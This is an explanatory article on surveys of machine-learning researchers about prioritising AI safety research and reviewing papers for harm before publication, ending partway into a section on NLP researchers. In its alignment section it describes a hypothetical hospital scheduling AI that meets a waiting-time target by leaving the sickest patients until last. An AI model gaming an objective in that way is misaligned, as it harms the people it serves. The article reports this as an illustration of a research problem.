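# AI researchers' support for safety research and for harm review before publication

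## What researchers were asked, and what the terms mean

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which computers learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers publish mainly at conferences, especially NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). Since 2016, survey teams have asked researchers who published at these and similar venues about the risks of their own field. Their questions relate to two proposals. The first is that society should give more priority to AI safety research, which aims to reduce the risks of AI systems. The second is that the universities, companies and government bodies where researchers work should discuss the possible harm of research before releasing it, and be prepared to withhold some of it.

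AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has asked AI researchers the question about safety research in its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). According to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, 352 people took part in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Only the 2019 GovAI survey covers both proposals. It is named after the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at the University of Oxford, where several of the team worked. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) reported its results in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, based on 524 researchers who answered in September and October 2019. Not everyone answered every question in either project, so individual results usually come from fewer people than these totals.

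### What counts as AI safety research

The two teams did not mean quite the same thing by safety research. In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the term covered AI-related work "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems" rather than at improving what the systems can do. The definition also left out any reduction in risk that comes about anyway as systems become more capable. AI Impacts gave four examples:

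- making algorithms easier for humans to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness
- research on long-term existential risks, that is, threats to humanity's survival
- formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified
- policy research on how to maximise the public benefits of AI

Zhang and colleagues rewrote the definition after consulting researchers who work on AI safety. In their version, safety research makes systems "more robust, more trustworthy, and better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Their examples were interpretable algorithms, systems whose behaviour matches what the operator truly wants, and systems that cope with adversarial inputs (data designed to fool them) or with distributional shift (data unlike their training data). The 2019 wording dropped the 2016 test of purpose, so work counts as safety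 research if it improves a system in these ways, whatever the team's reason for doing it.

Suppose a paper presents a way to keep a car's image recognition system accurate in snow, even though the system learned from pictures of sunny roads. This is safety research under the 2019 definition, which lists robustness to distributional shift as an example. It probably isn't under the 2016 definition, because the researchers wanted a more accurate system and the fall in accidents is a by-product of better capability. A paper on how governments might spread the gains from AI more widely would count under the 2016 definition, since it matches one of the examples, but not under the 2019 definition, since it doesn't make any system more robust or more obedient.

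The later wording covers much ordinary engineering that few machine-learning researchers would object to, and it omits existential risk from the list of examples. Both changes probably made it easier for respondents to favour more safety research. Zhang and colleagues caution that different definitions may explain some of the gap between their result and the one from 2016. Comparisons within the ESPAI series are more reliable because the 2023 questions were nearly all identical to those of 2016 and 2022, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

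The definition shown in the survey may have strongly influenced respondents' answers, since many knew little else about the field. In the 2019 survey, 15% rated themselves very familiar with AI safety research, and the questionnaire gave having worked on the topic as an example of that level. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of what divides AI experts over catastrophic risk, found that many highly skilled participants had limited exposure to core AI safety concepts.

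### What pre-publication review would involve

Few researchers in 2019 would have had a settled idea of pre-publication review, so Zhang and colleagues defined it before asking for an opinion. They defined it as a strong norm or policy of discussing the ethical implications of publication whenever work has some chance of adverse impacts. The discussion had to be informed (involving the lead and senior authors), substantive (lasting at least an hour) and serious (meaning it could lead to a real decision, such as not publishing parts of the research). Zhang and colleagues then asked respondents how much they agreed that machine-learning research institutions, including firms, governments and universities, should practise such review, and told them to consider drawbacks such as the time it would take researchers.

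This is a fairly modest proposal. A paper's authors could satisfy it by talking for an hour, provided they were willing to act on what they concluded. The definition includes no outside member, no criteria for judging harm and no rule about who decides if the authors disagree. A researcher could therefore agree with the statement and still oppose a committee with the power to forbid publication.

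Researchers can hold back part of their work and share the rest. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, lists levels of availability, from the idea alone, through an outline of the program, a detailed paper, the training data, the trained model and the source code, to a ready-made product. Each further level reduces the skill or money someone would need to misuse the work. A review could choose one of these levels, or a staged release, in which the institution publishes in steps and watches for misuse in between.

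### One paper and the checks it meets

Several other checks have similar names, and the easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one imaginary paper. In it, a doctoral student and two company researchers present a way to clone a person's voice from five seconds of speech. The method could restore the voices of people who have lost them. It could also help a fraudster impersonate a chief executive on the phone to the company's accountant, a type of crime that Hagendorff lists among the uses of faked audio.

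The student wants fifty volunteers to record sentences and judge which clips are genuine. Before she recruits anyone, her university's human-subjects committee reviews the plan. It asks who will have access to the recordings and whether the volunteers understand what they are agreeing to, and it can forbid the experiment or make her change it. Under the Common Rule, the US regulation on research with human subjects, the committee should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks it weighs, so it considers risks to the volunteers but not to the accountant. If the team had used only public recordings, it might not have needed the committee's review.

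The surveys themselves went through this kind of oversight. The consent page in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* refers participants with questions about their rights to Yale University's Human Subjects Committee. Zhang and colleagues did not release their full data because they had promised respondents privacy and had stated in their ethics applications that they would not share individual answers, a condition meant to protect the people surveyed.

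Pre-publication review would take place after the draft is finished but before anyone outside the two institutions sees it. The authors and their senior colleagues would ask who might misuse the method, how much the paper would help them, and whether banks or telephone companies need a warning. They could publish everything, describe the method but withhold the trained model, delay publication, or publish nothing. The university and the company might reach different conclusions, and the survey's definition does not specify whose would prevail.

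Without a harm review, researchers can finish a draft and post it the same day on a preprint server, a public archive for papers that have not yet been peer reviewed. They may also upload the code that day.

They also submit the paper to a conference. Over the following months, other researchers read it as peer reviewers and judge whether the method is new, the experiments are sound and the claims are justified. The organisers use their advice to accept or reject the paper. If it is rejected, the authors can't list a conference publication on their CVs, but the preprint remains available. On purely scientific grounds, a reviewer who thinks the method works very well has every reason to recommend the paper.

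At some conferences, a reviewer worried about fraud can refer a paper for ethics review. Advisers then consider the possible harm, and the organisers may ask for changes or reject the paper, as NeurIPS did with four papers in 2020. Zhang and colleagues describe this process as a form of pre-publication review. It differs from the review in their questionnaire because outsiders conduct it and the work may already be public when they do.

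Finally, suppose the company builds the method into a telephone app. Before launch, its staff test the model, perhaps by trying to clone voices without the speakers' consent, and managers decide whether to release it, restrict it or add safeguards. These tests can stop the company's app, but they come too late to stop a competitor that has read the paper and built its own. The company could also launch the app without publishing anything, and then only the committee's check and the safety tests, of these checks, would apply.

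### Why machine learning came to the question late

Other fields had argued about dangerous publications for years. Hagendorff points to nuclear physics, computer security and biology, where a 2002 paper on synthesising poliovirus raised fears of bioterrorism. In 2003 a group of journal editors and scientists stated that an editor may sometimes conclude that a paper's potential harm outweighs its benefit to society. Security researchers practise responsible disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw in a program withholds the details until a patch or another precaution is in place. According to Hagendorff, they also had more than twenty organisations and platforms for sharing information about threats, while machine learning had nothing comparable for the social harms of its applications.

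Part of the reason is how the field publishes. Machine-learning researchers embraced open access and often post their models and complete source code with their papers. Preprint servers removed the delay during which an editor might have raised a concern. Much of the research also takes place in companies, where Hagendorff notes that the usual academic publication process does not apply. He also points to attitudes, citing an article on ethics in mathematics. It reports that mathematicians who consider whether they would publish an algorithm that breaks encryption typically say they would post it at once, because "it's my right to publish whatever mathematical work I do".

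The human-subjects committee, the one formal ethics check that most universities already had, was poorly suited to machine-learning research. It was developed for experiments on people, whereas much of this research uses existing data. When a committee did review a project, its rules directed it to consider participants rather than society at large. This gap may have seemed harmless for a long time because misusing a machine-learning paper took scarce expertise. Hagendorff argues that this protection was eroding by 2019, as ready-made tools let people with little training generate fake text, images and voices. When Zhang and colleagues sent out their questionnaire that autumn, respondents had a current example in OpenAI, which was still withholding the largest version of its text generator, GPT-2.

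### How to read the answers

For the question about safety research, both teams offered five answers: much less, less, about the same, more and much more. A "majority for more priority" counts the last two together. If 15 of 100 researchers answer "less", 30 "about the same", 45 "more" and 10 "much more", the combined figure is 55%. It would also be 55% if 10 answered "more" and 45 "much more", although the second group feels more strongly. The difference appears in the average. If the answers are scored from −2 for "much less" to 2 for "much more", with 0 for "about the same", the first group averages 0.50 and the second 0.85.

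Some results are given as a median, which is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives "more" as the median answer on safety research. So at least half of the respondents chose "more" or "much more", but the exact share can't be worked out from the median alone.

The question about pre-publication review used a different scale, with four levels (strongly agree, somewhat agree, somewhat disagree and strongly disagree) and no neutral option. A researcher who thought review sensible for some laboratories and a waste of time for others had to lean one way or choose "I don't know". Some of those who answered "somewhat agree" or "somewhat disagree" may therefore hold no firm view. Zhang and colleagues included the "I don't know" answers in the total when they reported 59% agreement, and leaving them out would raise the figure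 to about 64%. The 2019 question on safety research also offered "I don't know", but the 2016 one did not.

Lastly, "more priority" does not specify an amount. Neither team told respondents how much money or how many people safety research had at the time, or what would have to be cut if it received more. One person may choose "more" with a few extra doctoral places in mind, and another may want to move a tenth of the field. AI Impacts asked what "society" should do, whereas Zhang and colleagues mentioned the technology industry, the academic field and governments, without asking which of them should pay. Support for more safety research also doesn't show which kinds respondents favor. *Expert Survey* (2025) had researchers from industry, academia and civil society assess 105 separate areas of technical research on AI reliability and security. And because every answer is relative to the level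 of effort at the time, someone who said "more" in 2016 and again in 2023 may have had quite different levels in mind.

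## Support for giving safety research more priority, 2016 to 2024

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, ESPAI included a question about how much society should prioritize AI safety research "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". About half of respondents answered "more" or "much more" in 2016, and about seven in ten have in each round since.

| Round | Whom AI Impacts invited | Respondents in the whole survey | "More" or "much more" |
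|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 49% |
| 2022 | a random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 69% |
| 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 70% |
| 2024 | 2023 authors at the same six venues | 1,580 | 72% |

The six venues are five AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. AI Impacts gives most questions to a random subset of its respondents, so the 70% for 2023 comes from 1,329 people, according to the paper on that round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). With a sample of this size, chance can move the result by about two and a half points in either direction. For 2016 the margin is at least five points. Chance can't explain the twenty-point rise between 2016 and 2022, but it could easily explain the small changes after 2022.

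Support also became stronger. In a January 2024 post quoted by the news site DailyAI, AI Impacts wrote that the share answering "much more" was "way up since 2016".

Zhang and colleagues give the 2016 result as 47%, citing the journal version of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the 2016 survey, whereas AI Impacts' page on the 2022 survey gives 49%. A later recalculation could plausibly explain the difference, though this isn't certain. AI Impacts has revised older results before. It changed the 2022 respondents' forecast for human-level AI from 2059 to 2060 after what Grace and colleagues describe as small changes to the code and better data cleaning. Rounding may also contribute, because each figure is the sum of two shares. At most 352 people answered the question, so two percentage points represent about seven people, and the trend is the same with either figure.

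The 72% for 2024 comes from Portfolio, a Hungarian business news site that summarised the survey round when AI Impacts released it in September 2026. AI Impacts had collected the answers in December 2024, so they can't reflect researchers' reactions to events in 2025 or 2026, including the almost daily warnings that Portfolio says industry insiders gave in the weeks before its article.

### When support rose, and why

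Almost the whole increase took place between 2016 and 2022. Support had already reached 69% in the 2022 survey, a few months before the release of ChatGPT. It rose by only one percentage point in the next survey, about fourteen months later in October 2023. The period between the two surveys also included the release of GPT-4, two widely signed open letters on AI safety, and the first moves towards regulation in the US, the UK and the EU.

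In the 2019 GovAI survey, conducted between the first two ESPAI rounds, 68% of respondents wanted more priority for safety research. Zhang and colleagues used a broader definition of safety research than ESPAI did, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the ESPAI series. Under the ESPAI wording, the share might have been 68% or 55%. The survey therefore doesn't show whether nearly all of the rise in support had happened by autumn 2019.

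In 2023, AI Impacts ran a small test of whether the definition of safety research affected respondents' answers. Some respondents saw the old definition with its four examples, and others saw the same text with a fifth example, methods to identify, measure and mitigate bias in AI models. The two groups' average answers differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance more than half the time if the extra example had no effect (p = 0.564). Researchers' answers evidently don't depend on every detail of the list. The test doesn't settle the comparison with 2019, however, because both versions kept the purpose criterion that Zhang and colleagues dropped.

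The cause of the rise is unknown. In each round, AI Impacts invited people who had recently published and did not follow the same individuals over time. Some researchers may have changed their minds, and newcomers may have arrived with different views. Including more venues in 2023 probably had little effect on the later results, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in that round gave answers very similar to those of the full sample wherever Grace and colleagues checked.

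Other ESPAI answers make it less likely that researchers came to want more safety research because they expected powerful AI sooner. AI Impacts asks when "high-level machine intelligence" will be feasible, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Between 2016 and 2022, the year by which respondents collectively gave this a 50% chance moved only from 2061 to 2060, while support for safety research rose by twenty points. The year then moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in the 2024 survey, while support rose by three points.

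Fear of extinction doesn't match the trend well either. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad long-run outcomes, such as human extinction, fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, but support for safety research did not fall. A more direct question about extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power had a median answer of 5% in both years. Portfolio reports that this median doubled to 10% in 2024, and support again barely moved.

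These comparisons are between whole groups, so the individuals most afraid of extinction may well be the most supportive of safety research. Still, the pattern suggests that much of the support has little to do with extinction or with when human-level machines will arrive. Researchers' answers about their worries also suggest this.

### An important problem, but no more valuable to work on

The 2023 survey's second set of safety questions was about the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue what people really want. Respondents first read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". For example, a hospital might tell a scheduling system to minimise average waiting times. The system could do so by treating quick, simple cases first and leaving the sickest patients until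 last, because the instruction didn't mention how sick patients were. Russell is concerned about the same kind of mistake in a system so powerful that people can't easily correct it.

AI Impacts then asked whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on the problem today, and how hard the problem is. Of the respondents, 41% called it a very important problem and another 13% placed it among the most important in the field, a majority of 54%. On difficulty, 36% rated it "harder" than other problems in AI and 21% rated it "much harder". Yet respondents did not generally consider it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

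That result can be reconciled with the 70% majority for more safety research in several ways. Alignment is only one part of the field as ESPAI defines it, and a researcher might want more formal verification or policy research instead. Adding people to an important problem also has little value if it is so hard that they are unlikely to make progress. The word "today" may have affected answers too, since someone could think that useful work on advanced systems has to wait until they exist. And a problem that is only as valuable as others can still deserve more people if few work on it now. Grace and colleagues don't separate these possibilities, but their results show that support for safety research in general shouldn't be read as a belief that alignment comes first.

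### What worries researchers most

In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven possible scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. They most often chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for the spread of false information, for example through deepfakes (86%). The share was 79% for large-scale manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations, and 71% for worsening economic inequality.

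The order hardly changed in 2024. Portfolio gives 83% for false information, 77% for manipulation and between 69% and 72% for the other three. 46% were equally worried about powerful AI with badly set goals, the scenario closest to Russell's argument, which is well below the figures for scenarios in which people misuse AI. Grace and colleagues point out that all these figures are ambiguous, since respondents may call a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both.

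*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that researchers at University College London ran in June and July 2024. They invited people with AI-related papers on a preprint server, including social scientists who study AI and scientists from other fields who apply it, so the 4,260 respondents are a broader group than the conference authors in ESPAI. The survey included multiple-choice questions and an open one, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% mentioned existential risk in their answer to the open question, which at first seems to contradict ESPAI. The team's own summary, RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that existential risk did not make the top ten.

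The team read the 3,718 answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three categories for one answer. These were the largest, together with some smaller ones that bear on safety research:

| Main worry | Share |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| General effects on society | 5.2% |
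| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Errors and other limits of performance | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3% as a corrective to what they see as the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks. It is good evidence that existential risk seldom comes first in researchers' minds. But the table has so many categories that every share is small, and even the most common worry reaches only 10.6%. Alignment and control, a closely related subject, is a separate category, and combining the two would give up to 7%.

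The question also allows only one answer. A researcher who thinks that deepfakes are certain to damage elections and that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity might reasonably name deepfakes, which would put her among the 97%. In ESPAI, she could express serious concern about both. Portfolio similarly notes that the two surveys used different samples and methods, and that the 3% doesn't refute AI Impacts' figures. Respondents to both surveys worry most about misuse and false information, and less about machines escaping control.

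The 3% is also consistent with the 72% support for more safety research. In ESPAI, work against malicious use, misinformation or bias can count as safety research, so a researcher who never thinks about extinction still has reasons to answer "more".

### No agreement on the pace of progress

Researchers distinguish between wanting more safety research and wanting to slow AI down, though people often equate the two. AI Impacts asked what rate of global progress over the next five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future", and told them to assume that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption removes the common objection that competitors would carry on if others slowed down. Respondents still split into three groups of similar size.

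| Preferred pace | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 34.7% | 34% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Faster | 38.4% | 34% |

The 2023 shares are sums from Grace and colleagues' results, and the 2024 shares come from Portfolio. The 2024 shares add up to only 97%, so small differences between the columns mean little. But support for a "much slower" pace grew from 5% to 9%, while the total share favoring a slower pace did not grow.

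If 72% want more safety research and 34% want slower progress, more than half of those who favour safety research don't favour slowing down. Many researchers see both large benefits and large risks. In 2023, 68% thought good long-run outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits. People with this view have a reason to prefer safety research to a slowdown, since it could reduce the risks without delaying the benefits.

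Opinion may have changed since. Cybernews, a technology news site, polled 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the poll, almost 40% wanted slower development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same poll, puts the share who favour slowing or stopping such development at more than half. Playtech also reports that 64% found it very or somewhat plausible that a system able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Almost half still expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.

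A majority for slowing or stopping would be well above the 34% of December 2024, but the difference is not enough to establish a trend. With 103 respondents, chance can shift a result by about ten points either way. Cybernews also accepted preprint authors, who need not have passed peer review at a leading venue, and it asked about the most advanced systems, whereas ESPAI asked about global progress in general. Someone who wants more AI in medicine and a halt to the largest models could answer "faster" to ESPAI and "stop" to Cybernews. The poll is best treated as a reason to examine this question closely in the next large survey.

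### Reasons for leaving the priority as it is

In 2024, 28% of respondents did not choose "more" or "much more". ESPAI's multiple-choice answers don't give their reasons, but other results offer several.

One reason some researchers doubt that safety research needs more priority is the belief that fears about AI rest on mistakes. In 2023 AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research. Of these, 11% answered "almost entirely" and another 44% "to a large extent". Some answers to O'Donovan and colleagues' open question express the same view. One respondent worried most about people's inability to see that current AI "is not intelligent but a fancy description of various statistical methods". On this view, the faults of AI systems are ordinary engineering faults, which developers will correct because customers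 won't pay for products that fail, so a separate push for safety research would add little.

Researchers who hold this belief don't always oppose more safety research. If the two random groups of respondents were alike, at least a quarter of researchers hold both views, since 55% blame misunderstanding and 70% want more safety research. They may think that the public fears the wrong things and that real problems remain.

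Another objection, made by O'Donovan and colleagues, is that AI safety as it has developed puts speculative long-term risks ahead of harms that are already happening and that fall more heavily on some people than on others. A researcher who agrees might hesitate to ask for more safety research, especially after reading a definition that lists "long-term existential risks" among its examples. Support did not rise when AI Impacts added work on bias to the list, which is some evidence that this reason is not common. But one extra example may not be enough to change someone's view of a whole field.

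Moving talented people from building useful AI systems to studying their risks also delays some of AI's benefits. Among O'Donovan and colleagues' respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and many expected improvements in education and work. The extra safety research might also achieve little, at least at first. *Expert Survey*, the 2025 assessment of research areas in AI reliability and security, lists a shortage of researchers with the necessary technical skills among the obstacles to progress. More money won't produce good research if nobody is trained to do it, although training people is itself one way of giving the field priority.

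Advocates of safety research tend to explain other researchers' lack of concern by saying that they haven't studied the subject. The 2025 survey of why AI experts disagree about catastrophic risk gives this some support, since it found that many skilled participants had little exposure to core safety concepts. Grace and colleagues observe that people who had thought more about AI risks seemed to give higher estimates of them. Neither finding proves that learning about the arguments makes researchers more worried, because those who are already worried have more reason to read about them.

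### More of what, and how much

Most surveys of expert opinion treat safety research as a single thing. *Expert Survey* gives this as a reason for its own study, stating that earlier surveys dealt with governance practices or general attitudes to AI safety and that none ranked the technical areas against one another. Participants judged importance and tractability (how readily work on an area is likely to bring progress) separately. This avoids an ambiguity in ESPAI's alignment questions, where a respondent who rates the problem as no more valuable to work on could mean that it matters less or that progress is unlikely. If the problem matters less, a funder should put the money elsewhere, but if progress is unlikely, a small grant to search for a better approach might be worthwhile.

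Neither AI Impacts nor Zhang and colleagues asked their respondents what share of research spending should go to safety. Yoshua Bengio, a leading machine-learning researcher whom Grace and colleagues list among the participants in the 2023 ESPAI, has proposed with others that a third of spending on AI research should go to safety. If a laboratory spent 3% of its research budget on safety, a researcher who wanted to double that share could fairly answer "much more" and still want less than a fifth of what Bengio and the others propose.

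## Support for reviewing papers for harm, and for openness

Support for pre-publication review is a harder test of researchers' commitment to safety than support for more safety research. Review would take up their own time and might stop a paper from being published, whereas they can leave safety research to others.

Zhang and colleagues contacted 3,030 researchers for the 2019 GovAI survey between 16 September and 13 October, and 524 (17%) responded. They invited people with papers at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, along with a group who had published there in 2015 and taken part in the 2016 ESPAI. They chose NeurIPS and ICML because they were the largest general conferences in the field and because AI Impacts had used them in 2016.

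A 59% majority of respondents agreed that firms, governments and universities should practise pre-publication review (20% strongly and 39% somewhat). Excluding "I don't know" answers raises the share to about 64%, which implies that roughly 8% of respondents chose "I don't know" and about a third disagreed.

The margin of error on the 59% is about four points, so a majority remains even at the low end. The strength of the support is less certain. Almost twice as many respondents somewhat agreed as strongly agreed, and there would have been no majority if a quarter of those who somewhat agreed had leaned the other way. In the abstract of their journal article, Zhang and colleagues wrote of "a strong majority" for both safety research and review. In a later, shorter version for the 2022 IJCAI conference, they kept that phrase for safety research, at 68%, but called the support for review "a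 majority", which fits the numbers better.

The same researchers had firmer views about some kinds of work. Of them, 58% strongly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to do so. Only 6% strongly opposed work on military logistics. In these questions, the use of the research was already known. Reviewers would often have to judge papers whose uses are not yet known, such as the one on the voice-cloning method described earlier, and it is harder to feel strongly about a harm that may never happen.

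The question also grouped together institutions that respondents trusted to very different degrees. Elsewhere in the survey, they rated their trust in various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations averaged above 2. The Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups, averaged 1.89. Trust was moderate in most Western technology companies and low in Facebook, Chinese technology companies and national militaries. A respondent might have welcomed review at a university but doubted that Facebook would do it properly, and could give only one answer for both.

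### Who supported review

Zhang and colleagues used regression to find what predicted support for review. Regression estimates how much the answers to one question tend to rise or fall with the answers to another. Researchers who were more familiar with AI safety or wanted it to have higher priority tended to support review more. Both links were statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce links so strong.

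Respondents rated their familiarity from 0 ("not familiar at all") to 4 ("very familiar"). Each additional point was associated with a 0.153-point higher score for agreement with review. Each additional point on the priority scale, which ran from −2 to 2, was associated with a 0.256-point higher agreement score.

Measured in points on these scales, the links are moderate. Someone who wanted safety to have "much more" priority would score about half a point higher on average than someone who answered "about the same" (2 × 0.256 = 0.51). That is half the distance between "somewhat agree" and "strongly agree", if those answers are one point apart. Someone who had worked on safety would score about 0.6 points higher than someone who had never heard of it (4 × 0.153 = 0.61), though only 3% of respondents said they were not familiar with it at all.

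The association in these figures doesn't show that learning about safety makes researchers favour review. Worry about misuse may lead a researcher both to read about safety and to support review. The influence could also run the other way, for example if a debate about whether to publish a paper gets someone interested in safety. Some people also tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire proposes, which would link their answers even if the subjects were unrelated.

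Zhang and colleagues asked about everything in a single questionnaire, so they couldn't tell which opinion came first. A better test would be to give a random half of a group of researchers an introduction to AI safety, then ask the whole group about reviewing papers for harm. If those who got the introduction were clearly more supportive, it would be reasonable to conclude that it had changed their minds.

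### What researchers thought must be shared

Zhang and colleagues also asked machine-learning researchers, who are used to publishing openly, how open research should be. Each respondent rated three aspects of research, drawn at random from seven, on a six-level scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time".

Support was highest for sharing a high-level description of the methods, which 84% of respondents said researchers must always share. Respondents thought researchers should almost always share the results and a detailed description of the methods too. They generally wanted researchers to share the code and training data, but didn't think this should be compulsory. Support was lowest for sharing the trained model, the finished system that other people could run, with 22% saying researchers must always share it.

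Most respondents wanted researchers to be encouraged to share every aspect of their work, so these answers don't amount to support for secrecy. The answers differed on what should be compulsory. Many reasons for not requiring sharing have nothing to do with misuse. A hospital's training data may contain patients' records, and a company may have spent a lot of money on a model it wants to sell. Zhang and colleagues asked what researchers should share, so the answers don't show how often respondents who allowed an exception had harm in mind.

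Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between company and academic researchers in how much secrecy they accept. This is limited evidence that the two groups agree, because each person was shown only three of the seven aspects. At most about 225 people therefore rated any one aspect, and once they are split between universities and companies, a modest difference would be easy to miss.

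### Holding both views at once

Many respondents must have supported both review and openness. If the people shown each aspect of research were typical of the whole sample, 84% of all respondents would insist on sharing a high-level description of the methods and 59% would support review. These percentages add up to 143%, so at least 43% of respondents would hold both views.

Their position is coherent because a review can restrict one part of a project and leave the rest open. The voice-cloning team could explain its method and publish the results but keep back the trained model, so that a fraudster would have to build one. OpenAI was making a similar choice with GPT-2 that autumn, after publishing a paper and a smaller version of the system. By the same arithmetic, at least 37% of respondents supported review and did not say that researchers must always share the trained model.

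Openness and harm review can still conflict. If a detailed description is enough for a competent programmer to rebuild the voice-cloning system, withholding the trained model only slows the fraudster down. The reviewers might then want to withhold part of the method, and a researcher who thinks methods must be shared "every time" would have to reject that. Respondents may not have noticed this conflict, because they probably had ordinary papers in mind when answering about sharing and unusual ones when answering about review. Zhang and colleagues' questions can't show which principle a researcher would give up if forced to choose.

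Wanting more priority for safety predicted support for review, but not a wish for less sharing. So this survey shows no sign that supporters of AI safety research favour secrecy in general. They may want review for the few papers that raise concern and openness for the rest, and some may value openness because it lets outsiders examine systems for faults. There were also fewer answers about each aspect of sharing, which made a weak link harder to detect.

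### Safety and governance experts in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) put a similar proposal to a much smaller and more specialised group in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Schuett and colleagues invited 92 experts from companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations, and 51 (55%) responded between 26 April and 8 May 2023.

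Respondents rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do. The term covered companies that aim to build AGI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and others doing similar research, such as Microsoft and Meta. One statement was "Before publishing research, AGI labs should conduct an internal review to assess potential harms." Of the 51 people who responded to it, 38 strongly agreed, 12 somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. Overall, 98% agreed, compared with 59% in the 2019 survey, and 74.5% strongly agreed, compared with 20%.

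Most of this gap probably comes from who took part. Schuett and colleagues chose people largely for their knowledge of AGI safety and governance, and they acknowledge a likely bias towards experts they already knew. The circle was small, as the Centre for the Governance of AI was behind both surveys, Markus Anderljung and Noemi Dreksler worked on both, and Allan Dafoe, another member of the 2019 team, is among the named respondents in 2023. Strong support from such a group is consistent with the 2019 regressions, in which researchers who knew more about safety and gave it more priority were also more favourable to review.

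The 2023 statement was also easier to accept. It concerned a few companies, whereas the 2019 question also covered every university. It did not require an hour's discussion or mention the time reviews would take. Nor did it require the power to withhold results, so a company could satisfy it by assessing the harms and then publishing anyway.

On average, 85.2% of these experts agreed with each of the 50 statements, and only 4.6% disagreed. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording contributed to this, because people who support a practice in principle may disagree about how to carry it out. The result for review is therefore more informative when compared with the experts' answers on related practices, some of which restrict access and some of which extend it.

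| What AGI labs should do | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Review research for harm before publishing it | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Release powerful models in stages | 92.2% | 3.9% |
| Publish the results of internal risk assessments, with exceptions for secrets and serious risks | 86.5% | 2.7% |
| Not open-source powerful models unless they can show that it is safe enough | 84.3% | 13.7% |
| Give independent researchers access to released models | 84.3% | 5.9% |

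The rule against open-sourcing a model (making it freely available for others to run and modify) drew the most disagreement. Seven people opposed it, while one opposed review. Experts seem less divided about having to consider harm than about having to withhold something.

The results in the table also resemble those from 2019. Most of these experts supported openness that helps people check a company's work, such as letting outsiders examine powerful models and read about their risks, but wanted companies to be cautious about releasing the models themselves.

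People who worked at AGI labs supported the 50 practices more strongly overall than the academics did, averaging 1.54 against 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2. Schuett and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on any single statement, including the one about review. There is therefore no sign that company employees resisted a check on their own papers, but the team had picked these employees for their work on safety and governance, so their answers can't be taken to represent their colleagues' views.

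When Schuett and colleagues asked for practices missing from their list, two respondents suggested some kind of internal review board. A permanent board would be a bigger commitment than the occasional discussion among authors and senior colleagues that Zhang and colleagues described.

### Language researchers and limits on sharing

A year earlier, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, 480 people completed the survey. The results cover the 327 who had co-authored at least two papers at Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) venues in the previous three years, about 5% of everyone who met that condition.

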